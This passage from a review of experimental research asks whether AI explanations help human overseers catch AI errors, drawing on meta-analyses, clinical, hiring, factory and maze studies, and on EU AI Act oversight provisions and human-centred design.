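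If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the overseer accepts a share *a* of its right outputs and a share *b* of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose people are choosing between two options, and an explanation makes them more likely to accept the AI's answer by the same amount *d* whether that answer is right or wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, their accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, a 10-percentage-point increase in acceptance raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. An explanation with no content could have this effect if it sounded confident enough.

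Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe this relationship and warn that accuracy can rise simply because people accept more of the AI's recommendations. They think looking only at how often people rely on the AI is equally misleading. An overseer who catches only 2 of the AI's 20 mistakes still improves on it if she never overrules it wrongly, because she gets 82 answers right instead of 80.

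The law requires an overseer mainly because of the 20 answers in 100 that the AI gets wrong. A bank that cared only about its total number of errors might still prefer 81 right answers to the 80 the AI would get alone.

### The average effect

The fullest summary of the experiments is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All of the studies gave people tasks with right and wrong answers and compared groups that received explanations with separate groups that did not. Haag reports the results as standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

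| People with AI and explanations, compared with | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI but no explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
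| The same, only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

These numbers are easier to read in percentage points. In an experiment reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), people guessed occupations with an AI's help. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so 0.52 is about 7 points and 0.09 is just over 1 point. People who get an AI's answer with an explanation clearly do better than people with no help, but nearly all of the gain seems to come from the answer.

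Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag checked each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as an unclear procedure for assigning people to groups. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in the 17 studies at low risk of bias (not statistically significant), 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the 4 at high risk. When he left out the 4 high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed statistical significance. When the comparison was with people who had no help, the more careful studies instead found the larger benefit. The better studies therefore confirm that an AI's advice helps people, but they cast doubt on whether explaining the advice adds anything.

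The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions, such as those from SHAP and LIME, were the only type with a significant effect, but the differences between the three types were small enough to be due to chance. The table therefore doesn't establish that attributions work better than counterfactuals.

Haag's data suggest that explanations only occasionally produce large benefits or large harms, which an average this small could hide. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and without them the average was still about 0.10. Four years earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions, but it covered only nine articles. With three times as many, Haag could detect an effect, though it was too small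 for most banks to notice.

Haag did not compare people with the AI working alone, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) did in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. They looked for human–AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (standardised mean difference −0.23). It tended to do better when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, although researchers have since re-analysed the data according to whether participants learned how their decisions turned out.

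If a bank's system predicts defaults better than the loan officer does, these results suggest that her changes to its decisions will usually make them less accurate, with or without explanations. That is a serious problem if oversight is meant as a general check on quality, but less so if her task is to catch a particular kind of mistake, such as a bias the system learned from its data. Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence on that task, because both pool results on overall performance. The evidence on catching mistakes comes from individual experiments that recorded what people did when the AI was wrong.

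### Overseeing a biased system

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that comes close to the case legislators have in mind, in which an explanation exposes a faulty reason. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

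Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the low bone density of elderly patients.

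Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table gives the change from that level.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models made clinicians' diagnoses much worse. Clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better with these models than those who didn't, which made up for little of the loss. But the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps might have made diagnoses slightly worse, or they might have reversed more than half of the loss, though not all of it. The experiment was too small to tell, and "explanations did not help" is a somewhat stronger conclusion than the results support. The University of Michigan reports that in one case, the heatmap clearly pointed outside the lungs of a patient who didn't have pneumonia, and some clinicians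 still diagnosed pneumonia.

This finding counts against the view that faithful explanations are enough. The heatmaps showed the bias, but to benefit from them, a clinician had to know that a bright patch marks an area the model relied on, notice that the patch lay over bone, and conclude that the prediction was worthless for this patient. Jabbour commented that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

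Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl used explanations that were much easier to read in their experiment on occupations. They asked 600 people, recruited online, to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and an AI gave a recommendation for each one. The AI was wrong six times, always in line with gender stereotypes. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

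One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The third group's highlighted words were associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The highlights came from two models, but the researchers picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so every group got the same advice. Schoeffer and colleagues chose simple models so the explanations would be faithful.

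The participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words. These differences could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was also a poor measure because the AI was right in only 8 of 14 cases. By the formula above, 10 extra points of blind trust would have changed accuracy by only about 1.4 points.

The explanations changed how people treated the AI. In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words in the explanations overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. They also rated its fairness lower, at 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.5. Across all participants, those who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. But the extra overrides fell on right and wrong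 recommendations alike, and no explanation made people better at telling the two apart.

Explanations had a more surprising effect on fairness. Without them, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words shrank the gap to about 10 points, because people who suspected sexism labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whatever their real jobs. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. Both groups saw the same biased recommendations, but the second group saw reasons that seemed legitimate and corrected fewer of the stereotyped errors about men.

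The gendered explanations narrowed the gap in errors between men and women, but mostly by moving mistakes from one group to another. An auditor who checked only that gap would conclude that the explanations had improved oversight, and in one sense they had, since errors were shared more evenly. With a system biased in a less familiar direction, people's reaction to the explanations might have widened the gap. The result is also a problem for anyone who relies on a supplier's explanations, because a model can discriminate without using any word that looks suspicious, and people seem to take the absence of such words as a sign that it is fair.

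The European Commission's Joint Research Centre went further and told overseers outright that the system might discriminate. In this experiment, which the EDPS cites, professionals in hiring and lending followed unfair recommendations as often as fair ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well.

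Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how many sums their chosen employee had solved or how much their chosen borrower had repaid. About a third of them worked alone, a third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. Plus and minus signs, calculated with LIME, showed how each characteristic affected the applicant's grade. The researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

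The professionals' oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues found that overseers sometimes overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences, including a clear preference for applicants from their own country.

The study doesn't show that the explanations caused this, because everyone who worked with an AI saw them. Overseers might have done even worse without them. The professionals may also have understood the explanations and followed the AI anyway. In the lending task, the generic model was right 92% of the time and the fair one 85%, and participants earned more if they picked applicants who performed well, so even someone who saw exactly how the generic model discriminated had a financial reason to follow it. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for clearer guidance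 on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Explanations designed to reveal bias may do better than general-purpose ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports fairer decisions in a parole experiment where the explanations were meant to draw attention to racial bias in the AI's recommendations. But the explanations had no significant effect on automation bias, and there were only hints that they reduced harmful over- and under-reliance. Racial bias also seemed harder to suppress than bias by sex, even though the explanations targeted race and nobody had told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex.

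### Where explanations helped

Explanations clearly helped people catch mistakes in a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had an entire shift of workers inspect pictures of products for missing, wrong or faulty components, as they do in their normal work. Each worker had 35 minutes for 200 pictures and could compare them with a picture of a faultless product. An AI gave every picture a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score and a heatmap of where the defect might be.

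Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. The table uses balanced accuracy, which averages a person's accuracy on faulty items and on faultless items so that both kinds count equally, even if one is more common.

| | Accepted right outputs | Overruled wrong outputs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
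| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

The factory workers did better on every measure with heatmaps, which is the result legislators hope for. These were real employees doing a familiar task. With heatmaps they let through about 3% of the AI's mistakes, compared with nearly 14% without, and they also trusted the AI more when it was right. They took no longer, at about five seconds per picture. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

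The radiologists' accuracy also improved with heatmaps, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, as in the example of the 100 cases. They overruled 50.8% with heatmaps and 57.7% without, a difference that may be due to chance. Their accuracy improved because they accepted more of the AI's correct predictions. They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heatmaps. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and about 68% without. Fewer false alarms spare patients worry and further tests, but the result is little reassurance to anyone relying on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes.

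One objection to the factory result is that a heatmap does more than explain a score. It also shows the worker where to look, which the score alone doesn't, and she can immediately check that spot against the reference picture. It hardly matters for the factory whether the heatmap helped by explaining the score or by directing her attention, but it matters a great deal for other uses of AI. For example, a loan officer who learns that income lowered an applicant's score by four points has nothing comparable to look at.

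Heatmaps don't help experts in every setting, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on medical scans, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. Only the gain from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked under the three conditions one after another, so practice might explain part of even the small gain seen with the heatmap.

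Explanations can also improve results without helping anyone catch a mistake. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which professionals could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, whose answer they saw only at the end. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of apartments. In the second, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Before starting, some of them saw graphs of how the AI generally used each piece of information, with three worked examples.

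Those who had seen the graphs judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated to the AI more often and with better results. This happened mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own and made them less sure of themselves. For example, a loan officer might see that the system puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new customer, realise that she has never paid much attention to this, and leave new customers to the AI. Neither the professionals' understanding of the AI nor the way they made their own predictions changed.

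This improves accuracy if people start out overconfident, as many of these professionals did. But it can also weaken oversight. An overseer who loses confidence in her own judgment whenever the AI disagrees with her will delegate more cases to it, including those in which the disagreement is a sign that the AI is wrong. The experiments don't test this, because a person who delegates a case never sees an output that she could reject.

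### How good is the evidence?

Senoner and colleagues fairly criticize most earlier experiments for using laypeople or oversimplified tasks. The participants who had to distinguish professors from teachers, for example, came from an online panel, earned five pence for each right answer and spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey. They had no particular knowledge of the subject to help them judge the AI's reasons, and little to lose from being wrong.

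But explanations have not consistently helped experts. Jabbour's clinicians and the neurosurgeons all knew their subject, yet they got little or no measurable benefit from explanations. The Joint Research Centre's participants were also professionals, though their task of choosing people for their skill at arithmetic was very different from real hiring. Expertise probably helps an overseer use an explanation, and it is hard to imagine laypeople achieving the factory result, but expertise clearly isn't enough.

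Experiments also contain too many AI mistakes to be realistic. Researchers need plenty of wrong outputs to measure whether people catch them, so the AI was wrong in 6 of 14 biographies, and half of the AI predictions that Jabbour's clinicians saw came from a biased model. A loan officer working through a long afternoon might see one wrong score in 20. She would probably be less alert than someone in a short experiment who has just seen the AI make a mistake, so the experiments may well overstate how often people catch mistakes in practice.

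Someone who works with the same system for months might learn where it tends to fail, but the little evidence here on learning is discouraging. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Several rounds may not show what people would learn over months, though, and the same article mentions child welfare workers in the UK who did correct an algorithm's errors.

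Many studies also measure what people think of explanations rather than whether explanations help them catch mistakes. The review of medical scans rated only 8 studies, about 16% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In the one it considered most rigorous, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misled them. The occupation experiment showed that people's sense of whether an AI is fair is a poor guide to whether a particular output is right.

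Accuracy is a better measure, but it treats all mistakes as equal. The radiologists who had only a score found 90% of the X-rays with lesions, while the AI alone found 71%, so a patient with a lesion would much prefer a radiologist. But the radiologists had lower balanced accuracy than the AI (79.1% against 82.2%), so by that measure the hospital should use the AI alone. The hospital could also set the AI to flag more X-rays, which would find more lesions but raise more false alarms. Haag acknowledges that his figures leave out other outcomes, including the time decisions take and what people learn in the long run.

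Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise the more basic objection that researchers can't call a decision bad without knowing what a good one would have been, given what the participant knew. In many experiments on AI advice, participants don't get enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. For example, they may not know how often the AI is right or how common each answer is. When they accept a wrong output, the researcher calls it overreliance, but a rational person with the same information might have accepted it too. Hullman and colleagues found that only a minority of the studies they checked had given participants enough information.

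The occupation experiment may have this weakness. Schoeffer and colleagues left out biographies that were too easy for the AI, and participants without explanations got 59.5% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps some of the biographies didn't contain enough information to tell a professor from a teacher. If so, no explanation could have helped participants spot the AI's mistakes, and their failure to do so is weak evidence about explanations in general. The factory workers were in a much better position, because a missing component is visible to anyone who looks in the right place.

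This objection weakens the claim that people use explanations badly, but it gives much less support to the claim that explanations would help overseers at work, who often lack the same information. A loan officer may not know how often her system is wrong about applicants like the one in front of her, and the file may not show whether this applicant will repay. If the information needed to spot a mistake is missing, an accurate explanation of how the system made the mistake won't supply it.

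## Why do explanations fail in some tasks and work in others?

The factory workers caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes, while the clinicians were misled by a biased model. Both groups had heatmaps, so the type of explanation can't account for the difference. Researchers have proposed three other factors: how much effort it takes to check the AI, whether the explanation gives people anything to check, and whether they have had a chance to learn when the AI is wrong.

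### The cost of checking

A loan officer who accepts a score without checking it isn't necessarily careless. Suppose 5% of scores are wrong, a mistake costs her 100 if she lets it through, and checking a score costs her 8 in time and effort. Checking saves her 5 on average (0.05 × 100) and costs 8, so she is better off trusting the system. If an explanation cuts the cost of a check to 3, checking pays. In general, she checks when

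$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the loss from missing it and *c* is the effort of checking.

Under this formula, an explanation can also discourage checking. If the printed reasons look so sensible that she believes only 2% of scores are wrong, she expects a check to save her only 2 and stops checking, even though checking has become easier. *L* is her own loss, which may be much smaller than the bank's.

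*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this account on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

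The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second. The figures appear to be log-odds, in which case 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were almost six times as high without the highlighted path.

| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes: no path, highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
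| Medium mazes: no path, highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard mazes: no path, highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Hard mazes: written path, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard mazes: bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlighted paths clearly helped only in the hard mazes. In an easy maze, following the AI's path takes about as much effort as solving the maze. Written directions, which people had to trace square by square, did no better than no explanation. Higher pay made people more careful. In a separate experiment, 76 people who could trade part of their bonus for an explanation gave up about two cents more per maze for a highlighted path than for written directions.

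In the most extreme version, the AI's path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a choice. But a program that can detect the illegal step could withdraw the suggestion instead, so this version gives little evidence about mistakes that the developer's software can't detect.

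Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the AI highlighted the answer. The effects looked small, so they stopped the studies early. They suspect that even the longer texts, at five paragraphs, were too quick to skim. That is plausible, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched. But it also shows a weakness in the account, because researchers who don't measure effort beforehand can attribute almost any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard.

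In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the reverse of the maze result. In their experiment with 200 people, feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions. The benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the explanations may have increased overreliance. The results probably differ because the explanations contained different information. Someone who can't solve a maze can still see that a path goes through a wall, but a list of influential features reveals a mistake only to someone who already more or less knows the right answer.

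### Something to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a general theory on this difference, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what the AI relied on, but they don't let the reader verify the classification. The review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find that out.

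On this view, the faithfulness of an explanation matters little for a single decision. If an AI reached its answer one way and justified it another way, the justification would still help as long as the reader could check it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as finding bugs or judging whether a model will work on new cases. But the view poses a problem for legislators, whose rules mostly require an account of how the system contributed to a decision. A bank could give its loan officer a perfectly faithful account of that kind, and she might still be unable to tell whether the score is right.

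Verification can also be partial. If a suggested path goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but another might lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze in which a person must find the nearest of three exits. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but showing only one path would not, because the person would still have to work out the other two. An employer choosing between three applicants is in a similar position if the AI explains only why it prefers one of them.

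Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. They judged that the explanations did so in five, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

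The split between explanations that work and those that fail may be less clean than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Some of those judgments look like close calls. For example, they count written arguments about a long document as unverifiable in one study but verifiable in another, where the arguments were interactive.

Studies outside their list are a fairer test. The factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues fits well because the reference picture let workers verify the AI's output. Their radiology experiment also fits if the heatmaps let radiologists check the spots where the AI flagged a lesion, but not confirm that the rest of the lung was clear. When the AI missed a lesion, the heatmap probably had little to highlight, which would explain why heatmaps reduced false alarms but didn't help radiologists find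 more lesions.

The abandoned Wikipedia studies fit the verifiability account less well. Fok and Weld recommend explanations like a highlighted answer in a text, but the highlighting seemed to make little difference. The effort of checking explains this better than verifiability does, because participants could easily find the answer without the highlighting. An explanation probably has to make the answer checkable and also make checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

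### What people already know

A loan score is a forecast, so no explanation can prove it right or wrong at the time of the decision. Fok and Weld point out that two loan applications can be identical, yet one borrower can repay while the other defaults. An overseer judging the score has to rely partly on what she already believes about applicants and the system.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud as they used an AI's predictions. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's help. For half of the cases, they saw LIME's calculation of which features had influenced the AI. For the rest, they saw the two most similar cases from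 the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases.

| | Alone | With AI and features | With AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to override the AI. Some had a strong sense of the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction. Some knew enough about the features to see that the AI's reasons were poor. Others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable in the case they were judging.

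Feature explanations tended to block the first route. Participants said the highlighted words made them think less or read less of the text, and they often deferred to the AI when they couldn't make sense of an explanation. In the professions task, when the AI was wrong and participants had been right on their own, those who saw feature explanations kept the right answer in 7 of 17 cases, compared with 15 of 20 for those who saw examples.

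*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers) describes a more worrying case of the same problem. Nurses working without AI easily handled some of the cases that an algorithm struggled with. But when nurses saw the algorithm's most misleading predictions, they became 96% to 120% worse at telling emergencies from other cases, so they could hardly tell the two apart or got them the wrong way round. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. These results are hard to explain by the effort of checking predictions, since the nurses could have judged such cases easily on their own.

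The examples in Chen and colleagues' study are also a problem for the verifiability theory, because they helped participants even though two other people's incomes can't prove what this person earns. They helped mainly by showing how accurate the AI had been on similar cases. In 23 decisions, participants saw that the AI had been wrong about both examples. Its prediction was wrong in all 23, and participants got 20 of them right.

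These results are only suggestive because there were so few participants and most had experience with machine learning. No group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful. When the AI was wrong, the examples mainly kept it from making people less accurate than they had been alone, but didn't make them more accurate.

A larger experiment suggests that the AI's record was the useful part. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them change their answers. Some participants also saw the two most similar pictures from the AI's training data, but not the birds' true species or what the AI had predicted for them. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong,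 they kept their answer 89% of the time with no explanation, 79% with examples, and 73% with both examples and highlighted features. The two studies differ in other ways, but examples that don't show whether the AI identified them correctly seem to do little except make its suggestion look better supported.

### Learning when the AI is wrong

If an AI's record on two similar cases is useful, its record over weeks of work should be more useful. But most participants in experiments never learn whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which had found no significant benefit from explanations. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback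 during the main task.

The table gives Hedges' *g*, a kind of standardised mean difference, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean human–AI synergy.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people had explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse with the AI than the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better. When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference is positive, but the true difference could easily be zero. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. For instance, a loan officer might see from the explanations that some scores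 rest mostly on length of credit history, learn from feedback that several of those scores were wrong, and start to distrust scores of that kind.

The evidence that explanations work better when people also get feedback is thin. The estimate for explanations without feedback draws on 148 results, but the one for explanations with feedback draws on only 24, from four studies. According to Fok and Weld, one of the four used tasks on which people assisted by AI outperformed both the AI alone and unaided humans even without explanations. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from the choice of tasks or participants. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time. In three studies that recorded each decision, they also found that people learned to follow a better-performing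 AI only when they had informative signals.

Explanations can also teach people the wrong thing. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, some participants received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They learned flawed reasoning that still hurt their performance once the AI was gone. Outcome feedback alone might not prevent this, because it would confirm that the advice was right.

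An overseer needn't discover an AI's weaknesses herself if the developer can tell her about them. Suppose 5% of the bank's scores are wrong, with an error rate of 20% for the tenth of applicants with short credit histories and about 3.3% for everyone else. If a wrong score costs 100 and a check costs 8, checking is worthwhile for applicants with short histories, where the expected loss is 20 (0.20 × 100), but not for the others, where it is about 3.3. The loan officer would then examine one file in ten and see 40% of the system's mistakes, without any explanation of individual scores.

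Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues (2025) in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task, where a person must keep adjusting a changing process. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also recommends that systems state what they are good and bad at, so people know where to apply their own judgement.

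Evidence is weak so far that having an AI assess its own abilities or explain its confidence helps people more than simpler information does. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who worked alone classified 78.0% of cases correctly, compared with 81.5% for those whose AI assessed its own abilities and 82.5% for those whose AI explained its confidence. Neither group with an AI reported understanding it better.

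### Decisions with slow or invisible outcomes

Many transparency obligations apply to decisions that produce little feedback. A factory can test a component the same day, but an employer needs months to learn how well its new hires are doing and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A judge who decides on bail may learn that a released defendant committed another crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and in hiring and bail decisions much of the feedback doesn't exist.

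Feedback is also missing mainly for rejections. If the loan officer overrides a low score and approves the loan, she or a colleague will eventually see whether the borrower repays, but if she accepts a low score that was wrong, nobody finds out. She can therefore learn when the system scores applicants too high but hardly ever when it scores them too low, even though the right to an explanation is supposed to protect applicants from wrongful rejection.

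Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act requires a bank to tell overseers how their past decisions turned out. Even if the law did, the bank could report outcomes only for the loans it had made. Article 13 requires developers to disclose the circumstances that lower a system's accuracy. That information may help a loan officer more than an explanation of each score, because it can draw on far more cases than she will ever see. But the developer's test data usually come from past lending, so they also lack outcomes for rejected applicants. To fill that gap, a bank would have to lend to some applicants it would normally reject and see who repays.

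## Does human-centred design make oversight work better?

A bank that cannot learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans can still give its loan officers more time for each file, a clearer screen, or the right to disregard a score without asking a manager. Human-centred design is a method for finding out which of these changes would help.

ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes a cycle in which designers study the people who will use a system, their tasks and the place where they work. They turn what they learn into requirements, build a prototype, watch people use it, and revise it until it meets the requirements. The standard prescribes only a process, so a bank could follow it faithfully and still build a system that provides no explanations.

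Suppose a designer spends a week watching loan officers. She finds that they have six minutes for each file, rarely open the page with the reasons for the score, and have to spend 20 minutes filling in a form for the manager if they overrule a score. A lawyer checking a transparency obligation would find that an explanation is provided. The designer would ask whether the officers can do their job in six minutes, and would probably work on the form first.

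### Automation and control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a system could give the officer more control without reducing automation. One of his examples is a camera, which automates most of the technical work while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. He criticises as "mind-limiting" an influential ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human, and each step up reduces the person's control.

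Shneiderman doesn't want high automation and high human control combined everywhere. Airbags need full automation because they have to act before anyone could approve it, and piano playing should stay under human control because people want to do it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation, with a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 among his examples, and against excessive human control, for which his remedies include locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that the right mix depends on context, such as how fast the system must act and how much people need to learn from the task.

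The argument that high automation and high human control can coexist rests on examples that suit it better than lending would. A photographer can see at once whether a picture is good, but a loan officer can't see at once whether a credit score is right, so letting her overrule the score gives her control over the decision without giving her any way to improve it. Green (2021) also describes an older problem in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask the same people to check the predictions, which can be harder than making them. High automation and high control can coexist, but probably only where people can see what the system has done and tell whether it is right.

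### Deciding before the AI does

People may accept an AI's answer just because they see it before forming their own. Medicine and aviation use checklists and enforced pauses, known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt snap judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools have adopted these techniques.

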